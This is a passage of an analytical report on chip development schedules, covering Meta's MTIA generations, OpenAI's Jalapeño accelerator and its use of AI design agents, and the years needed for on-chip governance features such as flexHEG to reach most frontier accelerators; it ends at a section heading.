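Meta hasn't specified which chiplets it carries over unchanged, but the network chiplets are good candidates. Bland, Antunes and colleagues (2026) explain in *HCCL* that each network chiplet on the MTIA 300 has six 800-gigabit-per-second ports. Together the two chiplets can move 1.2 terabytes per second, and ServeTheHome gives the same figure for the links between MTIA 400s.

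The compute chiplet clearly changed between the 300 and the 400. The 300 has 72 processing elements, small units that each do part of the calculation. The 400 has 96, but its 8-bit performance is five times as high, so each element does nearly four times as much work. Meta couldn't have achieved that by putting two of the old compute chiplets side by side. The 450 doubles the memory bandwidth, supports new low-precision number formats, and adds circuits for attention, the step in which a language model relates the parts of a text to one another. These changes probably require another new compute chiplet, even though 8-bit performance rises by only a sixth.

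Each new compute chiplet still has to go through every stage of design and manufacturing. It is probably the slowest part to design, so reusing the other chiplets may do little to shorten the lead time. Reuse mainly reduces the number of engineers Meta needs. If each design takes a year and a new chip is due every six months, Meta needs two full design teams, but if reuse halves the work on each chip, it needs only as many people as one full team.

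Chiplets can also ease the shortage of advanced wafers. Meta makes the 300's compute chiplet on a 3 nm process and its network chiplets on 5 nm, so only the compute chiplet competes for 3 nm capacity. But one late chiplet or HBM shipment still delays packaging, and the 500 will need up to 2.4 times as much HBM as the 300. Paul and colleagues report that Meta has signed a multi-year supply agreement with Samsung for memory chips. The agreement may reserve supply for Meta, but it won't make the memory faster to produce.

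### One rack for three generations

The MTIA 400, 450 and 500 will use the same chassis, rack and network equipment. Meta had to prepare a new system for the 400, which connects 72 accelerators closely enough to work as one machine, compared with 16 for the 300. The 450 will be the first chip to fully benefit from the shared equipment, because its engineers can skip most of the rack design and many of the power, cooling and network tests.

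Rack integration takes two months in the hypothetical 3 nm schedule, so sharing a rack can save at most two months on a program that goes well. It saves far more if it prevents a serious delay. SemiAnalysis, for example, reported a delay of over 12 months for Nvidia's new Kyber rack.

Meta can also install the MTIA 400 in older data centers that lack liquid cooling, because the racks can have their own cooling equipment. This shortens the wait for a suitable building, which still needs enough electricity. According to Rijo, each 400 draws up to 1,200 watts, or 86 kilowatts for 72 of them, before counting the CPUs, switches and cooling. If the MTIA 500 draws much more, the rack can support it only if Meta designed it with enough spare power and cooling.

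Meta may not know how much spare power it has until a chip has been in use for some time. Coburn and colleagues report that Meta cut the power budget for its MTIA 200 racks by nearly 40% after six months in production. If Meta released a chip every six months, the next one would already be arriving by then.

The shared network could also become a constraint. ServeTheHome reports that the 500 will focus more on scaling, as the industry moves toward groups of more than 72 accelerators. If Meta wants larger groups for the 500, it will probably have to extend or replace some of the equipment it planned to reuse.

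Some changes in workload don't require a new chip. Meta can connect each of the MTIA 300's 12 network ports either to other accelerators in the same rack or to other racks. Bland and colleagues describe an initial arrangement with eight ports for traffic within the rack, two for traffic between racks and two in reserve. Meta's engineering blog lists bandwidths of 1 terabyte per second within a rack and 200 gigabytes per second between racks, which correspond to ten and two ports respectively. Engineers can change this split by reconfiguring the network, but they can't raise the total bandwidth above what the 12 ports provide.

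All the chips share a software stack built on PyTorch, the AI programming framework that Meta created. Production models can move between GPUs and MTIA without chip-specific rewrites, which shortens the software work during bring-up. Making a model run efficiently takes longer. The important recommendation model that grew so quickly was half as cost-effective on the MTIA 200 as on GPUs when engineers first tried it. It eventually became 1.8 times as cost-effective, but the work up to its launch took eight months. With a new chip every six months, the next one would arrive before engineers had finished, although some of their work would carry over to a similar design.

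### What the Iris memo shows

In July 2026 Paul and colleagues reported on an internal Meta memo about a chip code-named Iris. According to the memo, testing took only six weeks and found no major issues, and Meta planned to start manufacturing the chip in September. Meta declined to comment.

The six weeks of testing reported in the memo is half the time that the hypothetical 3 nm schedule allows for bring-up and qualification, although the two figures may not cover the same work. The lack of major faults probably saved more time than the quick testing, because a respin with new masks would have added about six months.

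In 2024 Meta found that an MTIA 200 could lose its connection to the server under high load, because the chip's control processor, its internal network and the server were each waiting for another to finish. The problem affected about 0.1% of production servers running certain models. Engineers fixed it without a respin, using a firmware update that moved some data into the chip's own memory. A firmware update normally takes Meta 18 days to roll out, according to Coburn and colleagues, but in an emergency it can reach every MTIA chip within three hours.

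Iris is probably the MTIA 400 or 450. Paul and colleagues say only that it is one of the four chips Meta announced in March, but the 300 was already in production by then and the 500 is due last.

The timing fits the 450. If manufacturing began in September, fabrication and packaging would take until between January and March 2027, and Meta has promised mass deployment of the 450 in early 2027. Meta had also announced in March that it had finished testing the 400, whereas the completion of Iris's tests was reported in July. On the other hand, the 400 was next in line for production, and the memo may have described tests that ended months earlier. At Hot Chips in August, Meta presented the 400 in detail and only briefly previewed the 450.

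If Iris is the 450, the memo's dates are consistent with the March plan. If it is the 400, Meta would receive its first production 400s just when it has promised to deploy the 450 in large numbers, and would have to delay the 450 or introduce the two chips almost together.

It is also unclear whether manufacturing began in September as planned. Even if it did, Meta would probably not have finished production chips before January 2027.

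The memo's dates also allow a rough estimate of the time from Iris's tape-out to its first production chips. To finish six weeks of testing by July 9, Meta must have had samples by late May. If the samples took four to six months to make, tape-out was no later than late January 2026. The first production chips would then appear at least 11 to 15 months after tape-out, about twice the six-month interval between Meta's planned releases.

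The MTIA 300 may have taken a similar time to get from samples to production. Reuters reported in March 2025 that Meta had begun testing its first training chip, according to Rijo. That chip was probably the 300, which was in production by March 2026. By August it was training recommendation models. Meta says 40 of the chips spent about a quarter as much time on communication as an equivalent GPU cluster when training a model with 150 billion parameters.

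### Olympus and the limits of small changes

Meta's more ambitious plans have gone less well. It spent more than $2.5 billion on the chip startup Rivos, partly to get a design closer to Nvidia's GPUs and easier to program than its own. It planned to use the technology in a chip called Olympus but canceled the project after the acquisition, according to Ma, Xie and Martin-Prin (2026) in the SemiAnalysis article *Meta’s Infrastructure Team Needs A Culture Reset*. They write that the system and packaging were too ambitious and the software was far from ready.

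Meta will instead keep its existing architecture through a later chip, the MTIA 600. Phoebe, a new project that uses Rivos technology, is due to tape out in 2028. If it then takes as long as Iris to produce, it will reach data centers around 2029, more than three years after Meta agreed to buy Rivos. Some people at Meta think it could be canceled too. A six-month cadence is therefore realistic only for revisions of an architecture Meta already has. A new architecture takes years to develop, and meanwhile Meta has to keep improving the old one.

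Ma and colleagues are openly critical of Meta and rely partly on unnamed sources, so their account of Olympus is less certain than an official announcement. But the official dates for the 450 and 500 are only Meta's own targets, and neither chip has reached the promised mass deployment. Ma and colleagues also report that Meta's frequent changes of plan have led some suppliers to prioritize Amazon and Google. Because wafers, memory and packaging are all scarce, losing priority with suppliers could easily delay Meta by more time than it saves by reusing a rack.

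## OpenAI's Jalapeño and the nine-month tape-out

Meta plans to release chips every six months but still needs about two years to develop each one. OpenAI and Broadcom have reported a much shorter design period for Jalapeño, OpenAI's first custom accelerator. On June 24, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that the chip had gone from initial design to tape-out in nine months, which the two companies believe is the fastest development cycle of any advanced high-performance chip. Engineering samples were already running AI models in the lab at the clock speed and power planned for production, and the companies aimed to begin deployment by the end of 2026.

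A summary at the top of the announcement describes the nine months as the time "from design to production". That is wrong, because volume production still had not started in August.

### Where the nine months start

At the Hot Chips conference in August, OpenAI's engineers gave a more exact starting point for the nine months, counting from the first logic code (RTL), according to ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). Their timeline puts the architecture concept in late 2024 and tape-out in late 2025. *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026), a SemiAnalysis article for which OpenAI gave access to its labs, dates the tape-out to November 2025, so the RTL work began around February 2025.

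By then the project was well under way. Reuters reported that month that OpenAI would finish the design "in the next few months" and might test the chip before the end of the year (*OpenAI set to finalise first custom chip design this year*, carried by The Edge Malaysia). Tape-out came nine months later. Reuters' sources may have underestimated the remaining work, or OpenAI may have changed the design. The sources described a chip that could train models as well as run them, whereas OpenAI presents Jalapeño as a chip for inference.

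Several earlier dates could also count as the start. Bloomberg reported in October 2024 that OpenAI had been planning a chip for about a year, according to IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI to design “inference AI” chip with Broadcom and TSMC* (2024). In an October 2025 podcast from OpenAI (2025), its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had been working with Broadcom for about 18 months, or since around April 2024. Shan and colleagues count from the hiring of the first team in mid-2024, about 16 months before tape-out.

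The table shows the time from each of these dates, assuming the first deployment happens in December 2026 as planned. The last column runs to the end of 2027, when Shan and colleagues expect most of the production.

| Starting point | Approximate date | Months to tape-out | Months to first deployment | Months to end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI starts planning a chip | October 2023 | 25 | 38 | 50 |
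| Work with Broadcom begins | April 2024 | 19 | 32 | 44 |
| Hiring and design work begin | July 2024 | 16 | 29 | 41 |
| Architecture concept | November 2024 | 12 | 25 | 37 |
| First RTL | February 2025 | 9 | 22 | 34 |

The time to first deployment is more than twice the advertised nine months even when measured from the latest start date, and more than four times when measured from the earliest. Google's first TPU, a far simpler chip, took 15 months from the start of the project to first use.

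The starting point also affects how unusual the design speed looks. Futurum Group's *Jalapeño in Nine Months* calls 18 to 24 months fast for an advanced accelerator, counting from the concept. Counted the same way, Jalapeño took about 12 months, which is 43% less than 21 months, the middle of the range. Using the nine-month figure instead would overstate the saving at 57%. If the comparison starts with hiring, the saving is 24%. The hypothetical fast schedule for a 3 nm chip allows nine months from the start of architecture work to tape-out, so a team matching Jalapeño would need about three months more.

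### From tape-out to deployment

OpenAI had Codex, its coding agent, running on the chip in early 2026, according to the Hot Chips timeline, so first silicon arrived within about four months of tape-out, near the fast end of the usual range. Shan and colleagues mention only three months of bring-up by late August, which would put the first chips in May. OpenAI's own dates are probably more reliable, and they fit its president Greg Brockman's statement in October 2025 that silicon would be back "very soon".

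On August 25, OpenAI was still qualifying the chip for production and planned to begin deployment by the end of the year, according to its *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026). The company expected only a limited number of systems in 2026 and more in 2027, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026). In early December, it was still unconfirmed whether any Jalapeño systems were serving customers.

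The first systems will be a small fraction of the planned total. In October 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that it would deploy 10 gigawatts of its own accelerators with Broadcom, starting in the second half of 2026 and finishing by the end of 2029. Shan and colleagues give 100 megawatts, or 1% of that total, as the next goal after the first production use. Each Jalapeño system has 128 accelerators and draws about 160 kilowatts, so 100 megawatts would power around 625 systems, or 80,000 accelerators, ignoring the power used for cooling.

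By August, TSMC was already making a revision of the nine-month design, called B0, which Shan and colleagues expect to deliver about 25% more performance per watt than the original A0 chips. The label suggests that the transistors changed, which would require a full new mask set. If the B0 wafers started in August, fabrication and packaging would finish between December and February. The first deployed systems may therefore have to use A0 chips or a small early batch of B0.

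The samples reached their production clock speed in June, but OpenAI has since raised its target. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* reports that the lab chips ran at 1.70 GHz and that OpenAI planned to reach 1.80 GHz.

Companies can gain or lose a lot of time after tape-out. According to Shan and colleagues, Nvidia finished Rubin's tape-out in October 2025, one month before OpenAI finished Jalapeño's. Rubin was shipping in volume within about a year, while most of Jalapeño's production is due about two years after tape-out. Nvidia had reserved enormous amounts of supply and could adapt its existing Blackwell rack, but OpenAI had to prepare its first rack and write most of its software from scratch.

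Finished chips may then have to wait for a place to run. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, told investors in September that the company could ship "significantly more" AI chips, but he worried about whether customers could deploy them on time (Millward, 2026, *Broadcom Q3 Results*). Tan was speaking about Broadcom's customers in general, but OpenAI is one of the largest.

### What Broadcom and a narrow target saved

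Brockman said that OpenAI could not have started building chips "from a total standstill" without Broadcom. OpenAI's chip team had about 20 people in October 2024, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-OpenAI builds first chip with Broadcom and TSMC, scales back foundry ambition* (2024). By the following February it had 40. A team that small could not have designed every part of a 3 nm accelerator in nine months. OpenAI did the core design, and Broadcom contributed its knowledge of connectivity and other areas, according to Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026).

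Jalapeño's network links are a good place to reuse earlier work. Each carries 200 gigabits per second through partly analog circuits, whose behavior is harder to simulate reliably than that of ordinary digital logic. A company designing such circuits for the first time may need test chips before it can trust them. Reuters reported in 2024 that Broadcom already supplied its customers with designs for moving data on and off a chip.

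Jalapeño puts these links on a separate chiplet beside one large compute die, so engineers could work on the compute die without repeatedly changing the layout of the network circuits. Neither company has said how much of the chiplet came from an existing design.

Broadcom's packaging expertise probably saved time too, especially its longer experience with placing HBM and several dies side by side. Futurum Group credits Broadcom's decade of packaging work for customers such as Google, but may be wrong to highlight a new method of stacking dies on top of one another. Shan and colleagues describe Jalapeño as using CoWoS and don't mention stacked compute dies. Broadcom began production shipments of the stacked design only in February 2026, after Jalapeño's tape-out.

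Broadcom's Tomahawk network switches and the racks from Celestica, an electronics manufacturer, give OpenAI fewer new parts to test before installation, but they don't shorten logic design.

OpenAI also hired Richard Ho, who leads the program, and Thomas Norrie, both of whom had worked on Google's TPUs. According to Shan and colleagues, Jalapeño's main calculation unit resembles a TPU's, so the team was working with a familiar kind of design even though it started from scratch.

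OpenAI also designed the chip for a narrow purpose, running language models, and continued to rely on Nvidia and others for training. The chip had no older customer software to support. The compute die contains 64 core slices, each with its own share of the memory, so engineers could reuse much of the logic and layout from one slice to the next.

Jalapeño uses TSMC's 3 nm process and HBM4, which only Nvidia and AMD had adopted earlier, and 128 of the chips are connected in one rack. So OpenAI, unlike Google with its first TPU, did not save time by choosing old technology. Jalapeño can also run models other than OpenAI's own. In OpenAI's tests, it ran three open-weight models with 1.5 to 1.9 times the peak output per watt of Nvidia's Blackwell systems. Nvidia's Rubin is a more relevant competitor for a chip arriving in 2027. Shan and colleagues find the two roughly equal in output per dollar,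 although the Rubin figures include a speed-up technique that Jalapeño had not yet used.

### What the AI agents did

Ho said at a Synopsys event, in remarks quoted by Futurum Group, that engineers started hundreds of AI agents that worked overnight on verification, timing repairs (known as timing closure) and reducing circuit area. An agent runs the design tools, reads the logs, works out what went wrong, changes the settings and tries again. Ho said this was much less straightforward than having an agent write and test software.

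The advantage comes mostly from running many attempts without waiting for a person. Suppose a timing run takes six hours. An engineer who starts one in the evening learns by morning whether one set of changes worked. With enough computers and software licenses, a hundred agents can try a hundred sets in the same night and begin a second round before the engineer returns. Engineers still decide what the chip should do and which results to accept.

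At Hot Chips, the team said it had used an internal OpenAI model with XLS, a language for describing hardware. Engineers repeatedly simulated workloads, changed the RTL, and checked the effect on verification and physical design, rather than completing the specification first. They accepted major changes until the day they froze the RTL. Late changes can delay a chip by months, as they reportedly did with Maia 200, but faster checks reduce the delay each change causes. OpenAI says only that the freeze happened in 2025, so it is unclear how much of the nine months remained for the final layout.

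AI made modest but useful reductions in area, shrinking the matrix unit, which does most of the chip's arithmetic, by 10% and another calculation unit by 8%. OpenAI also reported a 56% improvement over a human design for a circuit that multiplies 16-bit numbers, but ServeTheHome doesn't say whether the improvement was in power, speed or area. Shan and colleagues note that OpenAI did not give the voltage and temperature for its comparisons.

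Brockman gave the only figure for human time, saying that experts who reviewed the AI's optimizations often found them already on their own lists, but behind some 20 other tasks, and would have needed another month to reach them. The team had a fixed deadline with Broadcom and kept the agents running until it arrived, so some of the benefit went into a better chip, and the month is not a measure of how much earlier the chip taped out. Brockman also said that AI had shortened the schedule, and told CNBC that the size of the effect was "very surprising to us", according to All About Circuits.

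Broadcom had seen less benefit from AI. In the October 2025 podcast, a month before tape-out, its semiconductor president, Charlie Kawwas, said AI was doing the work of dozens of software engineers, but on hardware "we're not there yet". Broadcom handled much of Jalapeño's physical implementation, so AI probably sped up OpenAI's part of the project more than Broadcom's.

AI also shortened the work on finished chips. OpenAI used Codex to get three models running at high performance within two months, none of which were in its original production plan. For selected parts of one model, AI-written programs ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as those by human experts.

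### How much of the schedule AI can remove

Nvidia has reported a much larger gain in verification. At Computex, a trade show in mid-2026, the design software company Cadence presented agents that run simulations and mathematical checks on a chip's RTL. Futurum Group's *Cadence and Synopsys Accelerate Agentic EDA Race at Computex* reports that the agents cut a typical five-week loop at Nvidia to less than a day, more than 40 times as fast. I-Connect007 describes the figure as part of Cadence's product announcement. Cadence sells the tool, and the result covers only one loop, not the verification of a whole chip.

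The published gains cover very different parts of a project:

| Stage | Reported gain | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture studies at Google | Half the time to set up and analyze simulations | A target, not a result |
| RTL validation at Nvidia | Five weeks to less than a day | Supplier's figure for one loop |
| Arithmetic circuits at OpenAI | Improvements that experts needed another month to reach | Part of the gain went into quality |
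| Floorplanning at Google | Months to hours | One step, and researchers dispute the comparison with rivals |
| Software for new models at OpenAI | Three models within two months | No comparison without AI |

How much the Nvidia result could shorten a whole project depends on how much of verification it speeds up. In Wang's hypothetical project, verification takes 35% of the schedule. The project would be 34% shorter if every part of verification became 40 times as fast, but 17% shorter if the faster loops made up only half of verification.

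A simpler calculation is to halve the entire design period and leave everything after tape-out unchanged:

share of schedule saved = (design time ÷ 2) ÷ (design time + time after tape-out)

The first two rows below use the ordinary 3 nm schedule, with 21 months of design and 15 months from tape-out to large-scale deployment. The last two assume OpenAI halves Jalapeño's nine months again.

| Program | Design (months) | After tape-out (months) | Total with design halved | Share saved |
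|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chip, no respin | 21 | 15 | 25.5 | 29% |
| Ordinary chip, one six-month respin | 21 | 21 | 31.5 | 25% |
| Jalapeño, to first deployment | 9 | 13 | 17.5 | 20% |
| Jalapeño, to end of 2027 | 9 | 25 | 29.5 | 13% |

Halving design time saves an ordinary program 10.5 months, which could be enough for its chip to compete with an earlier generation of Nvidia chips. Halving it again saves only a few more months, because manufacturing and the production ramp already take most of the time. A company with a chip in Jalapeño's position would gain more by cutting six months from its production ramp than by halving its design time again.

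### A lasting change or a favorable start

Futurum Group argues that Jalapeño proves a nine-month cycle is possible, but not that other companies can copy it. In its view, the result depended on Broadcom's existing technology, OpenAI's knowledge of its own workloads and OpenAI's private AI tools, and without any one of them the schedule would probably have been closer to the norm. Neither OpenAI nor Broadcom has published how many months each factor saved, so this is a judgment.

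Broadcom's help can't fully explain the speed. Broadcom also works with Google and Meta, which have more experience designing accelerators and access to many of the same kinds of blocks. It joined OpenAI in calling Jalapeño's cycle the fastest ever, so it presumably hadn't matched that speed for those customers. OpenAI's use of AI is the most obvious difference, but OpenAI also had a new architecture with no old software to support, and it started counting from a favorable point.

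Most likely, Broadcom's existing work made a schedule of about a year realistic for a new team, and AI then removed some months and improved the chip. AI's contribution should grow, because OpenAI designed Jalapeño with earlier generations of its models, and the much larger gain at Nvidia came after Jalapeño's tape-out. Other companies can also buy agents from Cadence and Synopsys without training a leading model themselves. Faster design is therefore likely to last, even if nine months remains unusual for a first chip.

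The second-generation chip will be a better test. In August 2026 OpenAI described it as "deep in development", with a third generation taking shape. If the RTL work had started immediately after Jalapeño's tape-out in November 2025, another nine-month cycle would have ended that month. OpenAI announced no tape-out then, so the work started later, was taking longer, or had reached tape-out without an announcement.

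A second tape-out in nine months or less would show that the first wasn't luck, but it wouldn't prove that AI was responsible for the speed, because OpenAI can now reuse its verified blocks, rack and software. To separate the effect of AI from that of reuse, OpenAI would have to publish when RTL work started, how much of the logic was new, and how many revisions the chip needed before volume production. A fast cycle for a largely new compute die would be strong evidence that AI was responsible, but a slower one would be harder to interpret because the chip might be more ambitious.

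If OpenAI changed partners, that would also help show how much its design speed depended on Broadcom. In *OpenAI Picked Broadcom for Its First Custom AI Chip*, Ehsan (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had disclosed a chip partnership with Samsung, and asked whether Samsung had taken any work from Broadcom. If the agreement covers only memory or manufacturing, it will reveal little about design speed. Anthropic, which confirmed in August that it wanted to build its own chip design team, may be a more independent test. Like OpenAI, it has leading AI models, but it would start without OpenAI's two years of work with Broadcom.

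## FlexHEG and the years needed to build governance features into chips

Faster chip design also brings new chip features sooner, but a feature takes longer to have an effect than a chip does, because chips with the feature must first reach data centers and then outnumber older ones. This delay is a problem for on-chip governance mechanisms, which are features in a chip or its firmware that help verify or limit where or how someone uses the chip. Published estimates range from a few months for a firmware feature to about eight years for new hardware to be in most of the important chips.

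Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG, are among the most ambitious of these mechanisms. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a guarantee processor that observes the accelerator's work, checks it against agreed rules and signs a certificate if it complies. A secure enclosure protects the hardware from tampering. An AI developer could then prove, for example, that a training run stayed below an agreed amount of computation, without showing anyone its code or model. This would be most useful for international agreements, because rival countries may not trust any inspector with access to their code and models. The rules can change later only if enough of the parties named in advance approve.

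The certificates can cover a chip's past or future use, as Aarne and Petrie explain in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025). For past use, a tamper-evident enclosure is enough, because inspectors can check it afterward. For promises about future use, the enclosure also has to disable the accelerator if someone breaks in, which takes more hardware and probably more time to develop.

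### Four places to add the feature

A chip company can build the guarantee processor into the accelerator's main die, package it as a separate chiplet, or put it on the accelerator's circuit board. A processor on the main die can best monitor the accelerator's work and is the hardest to interfere with. The same masks print the processor and the accelerator, so every chip of that design includes both. But only the chip company can make this change, it probably takes years for each type of accelerator, and it can't be applied to accelerators already sold. Outsiders may also find it hard to check a feature spread throughout a secret design. Petrie and Aarne suggest a self-contained block with a published design instead.

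How hard the block is to design also depends on its position. Nvidia's H100 exchanges about 3 terabytes per second with its HBM, but only 128 gigabytes per second with its server over PCIe. A processor that inspects all memory traffic must therefore handle about 23 times as much data as one at the PCIe connection. It may also need a redesign whenever a new generation brings faster memory.

Companies can instead retrofit existing accelerators with separate parts. Nvidia's server trays may have free slots for a plug-in card. Companies could also replace the network interface controller (NIC), the chip that connects accelerators to the wider data center network. Amazon already uses its own NICs in its Nvidia racks. A rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs has one NIC for each GPU, so 1,000 racks would need 72,000 replacements. Large cloud companies also have their own network protocols and encryption hardware,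 which would be costly to change.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates that one version of flexHEG could probably be ready for retrofitting after less than two years of design and testing. That is plausible for a simple part, since Google's first TPU, also a plug-in card, took 15 months. Engineers could save more time by using FPGAs, which need no new masks.

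An owner can separate a retrofit from the accelerator more easily, so a retrofit depends more on the enclosure. An enclosure around a whole tray or rack is probably quicker to develop than one for each chip, but technicians can't open it for repairs without weakening the guarantee. Meta recorded 268 GPU-related failures in 54 days while training a model on 16,384 H100s, which Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, converts to about one failure per GPU every nine years. At that rate, a sealed rack of 72 GPUs would have about eight failures a year. Some would be temporary, but the rack would still need spare accelerators.

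Firmware takes much less time to develop because it uses hardware the chip already has. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) proposes firmware that lets an accelerator run only with a license from a regulator. Each license allows one chip a fixed number of clock cycles. The chip counts them and stops when they run out. The example license allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last about a week at 1.7 GHz.

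Petrie estimates three months for a proof of concept and six for a more robust version. In the best case, new and already sold chips could have the firmware within 12 months. The task is probably simpler than adding the limits on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia put on its chips in 2021, because the firmware doesn't have to distinguish one kind of work from another. But the chip company has to write or approve the firmware, which can't be more secure than the security hardware already on the chip.

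Software on the CPUs that manage the accelerators is the easiest place for an outside company to start. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that can produce a record of which programs ran. The record is hard to fake, but the developer can still choose to run other programs with no checks in them. Software can therefore help to show how someone used a chip, but can't prevent other uses. When Petrie and Aarne wrote in April 2025, Nvidia's version was limited to a single server. They don't estimate how many months this option would take, but they recommend developing the checks in software before running them on a guarantee processor.

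### What the 3.7 to 7.9 years rest on

For the built-in version, Petrie and Aarne add two ranges:

1 to 4 years to change all leading designs + 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace older chips = 3.7 to 7.9 years

The timeline runs from when the manufacturer begins active work until accelerators without flexHEG are no longer useful for developing the most advanced AI models. It excludes any earlier time spent on research, negotiation or legislation. If a manufacturer had begun work in December 2026, the timeline would end between August 2030 and late 2034.

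They call the range of 1 to 4 years "a rough estimate". In a footnote, they add that Nvidia doesn't publish its design times and that some sources, which they don't name, put a major architecture change at three years from design to rollout. Using that three-year figure instead of the range gives a total of 5.7 to 6.9 years, in the upper half of their estimate.

One year is too short for a new circuit on the main die. In the hypothetical 3 nm schedule, even a feature that was ready on the day of the design freeze would take 18 months to reach data centers. A change to the circuit board could be faster because it needs no new masks for the accelerator. The upper figure of four years is realistic, especially because it has to cover every leading design, including the slowest company's.

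The estimate of 2.7 to 3.9 years for displacing older chips comes from an Epoch AI analysis of Nvidia's accelerators through the end of 2024. Epoch AI estimated total sales from Nvidia's revenue, then divided them among chip generations using a dataset of known data centers. The dataset covers only about a fifth of Nvidia's sales, so the estimate depends on the other four-fifths having the same mix of generations. The analysis leaves out Google's TPUs and other custom accelerators.

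According to Epoch AI's own summary, a generation falls below half of Nvidia's total computing power around four years after its introduction. Petrie and Aarne instead measure from the launch of the next generation until the old one becomes much less important. Volta, Nvidia's 2017 generation, fell below half in the third quarter of 2021, more than four years after its introduction. Its successor, Ampere, first appears in the data in the second quarter of 2020, and Volta's share dropped below 10% three years later. Those three years are within the range of 2.7 to 3.9 years, but Volta is only one case.

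Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG ready for large-scale deployment by 2027, because they expected many of the data centers built from 2025 to 2030 to remain important afterward. New circuits are now very unlikely to meet that date, because a feature would have had to be in a design frozen by about June 2026 to reach data centers by the end of 2027. Retrofits and firmware are the only realistic ways left to meet the target.

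### Why the other estimates differ

In *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Aarne, Fist and Withers propose a hardened security module on every high-performance data center accelerator. The module would check that the chip had valid, up-to-date firmware and, where required, an operating license. They estimate that the technical work would take leading firms 18 months to 4 years. The lower figure is possible because current AI chips already have parts of the design. Most of the remaining work is on protection against tampering.

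In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) also attributes to the same report an estimate of four more years before enough chips have the feature. The two periods add up to 5.5 to 8 years, and the upper limit is almost the same as that of Petrie and Aarne's estimate.

| Source | What has to happen | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Petrie, firmware | Proof of concept | 3 months |
| Petrie, firmware | More robust version | 6 months |
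| Petrie, firmware | Deployment on new and sold chips | 12 months at best |
| Scher and Thiergart, retrofit | Design and testing of one version | Under 2 years |
| CNAS, built in | Development by leading firms | 18 months to 4 years |
| Petrie, built in | Deployment with new chips | 2 to 4 years |
| Petrie and Aarne, built in | Changes to all leading designs | 1 to 4 years |
| Petrie and Aarne, built in | Displacement of older chips at the frontier | 3.7 to 7.9 years |
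| CNAS, as Ansari reports it | Development and wide deployment | 5.5 to 8 years |

The estimates differ mainly because they cover different things. Petrie's three-month estimate is for a working demonstration of one simple function on chips that customers already own. CNAS's 18-month estimate is for a much more secure module, but the chip that contains it may still have to be manufactured. If those 18 months end at a design freeze, the hypothetical schedule adds another 18 before deployment, for a total of three years, which matches the figure in Petrie and Aarne's footnote.

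Development time also depends on how secure the feature must be. A feature for cooperative companies under domestic law could use firmware and occasional inspections. A treaty between rival states needs hardware that a well-resourced government can't easily defeat, and testing that hardware takes longer. CNAS proposes adding security in stages, starting with firmware on exported chips, then tamper-evident enclosures, and then stronger protection in later chip generations.

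The longer estimates come from a small group of people, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Onni Aarne co-wrote both the CNAS report and the flexHEG estimate, and Petrie cites the CNAS report in giving a range of 2 to 4 years for hardware. None of the estimates comes from timing an actual project. Ansari lists on-chip measurement of computation, a central part of many proposals, among the mechanisms that still need research and development.

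### How a feature spreads

The time a feature takes to spread depends mostly on how fast the installed base grows. Suppose that all the accelerators in use have a total computing power of N on the day when every new chip starts to include the feature. If the installed base grows by a factor of G each year, it reaches N × Gᵗ after t years. Chips without the feature still provide N, because nobody has added to them or taken any away. Their share is N ÷ (N × Gᵗ), or G⁻ᵗ, so

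share with the feature = 1 − G⁻ᵗ

This share can rise quickly even if the old chips stay in use. If the installed base grows 2.5-fold in a year, the old chips make up at most 40% of it at the end of the year.

In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If sales keep growing at a steady rate, the installed base will eventually grow at the same rate. The two rates are already close. In November, Epoch AI estimated that total computing capacity had grown 2.6 times over a year.

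| Growth per year | Share after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Time to reach 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 33% | 56% | 70% | 5.7 years |
| 2 times | 50% | 75% | 88% | 3.3 years |
| 2.5 times | 60% | 84% | 94% | 2.5 years |
| 3.3 times | 70% | 91% | 97% | 1.9 years |

The formula fits Nvidia's last two completed transitions in Epoch AI's data. Between the third quarter of 2020 and the fourth quarter of 2022, Nvidia's installed base grew eightfold, or 2.5 times a year. If every new chip had been an Ampere, Ampere's share would have reached 88%, and Epoch AI estimates it was 87%. From early 2023 to the end of 2024, the installed base grew fourfold. The formula gives 75% for Hopper, the next generation, and the estimate is 77%. The formula came this close because new generations quickly took over Nvidia's sales.

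Petrie and Aarne estimate that displacing older chips would take 2.7 to 3.9 years, but they don't specify how small the older chips' share has to become. According to the formula, at the growth rate in the data they used, 2.3 times a year, older chips would have 11% of total computing power after 2.7 years and 4% after 3.9. At the 2026 data's rate of 2.5 times a year, older chips would reach those shares only slightly sooner, after about 2.5 and 3.5 years.

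Slower growth would lengthen it much more. Epoch AI earlier estimated that the installed base had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, and it reports that the base tripled in 2025. Sales growth has also fallen from roughly sixfold in 2023. There are signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but Epoch AI considers them statistically insignificant and notes that they may reflect a pause before Nvidia's Rubin chips. Petrie and Aarne doubt that exponential growth can continue past 2030, because data centers would start to need a significant part of the world's electricity. If the installed base grew 2.5-fold in the first year, twofold in the second and 1.5-fold in the third, it would reach 7.5 times its original size, and the feature's share would be 87% instead of 94%.

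### When the assumptions fail

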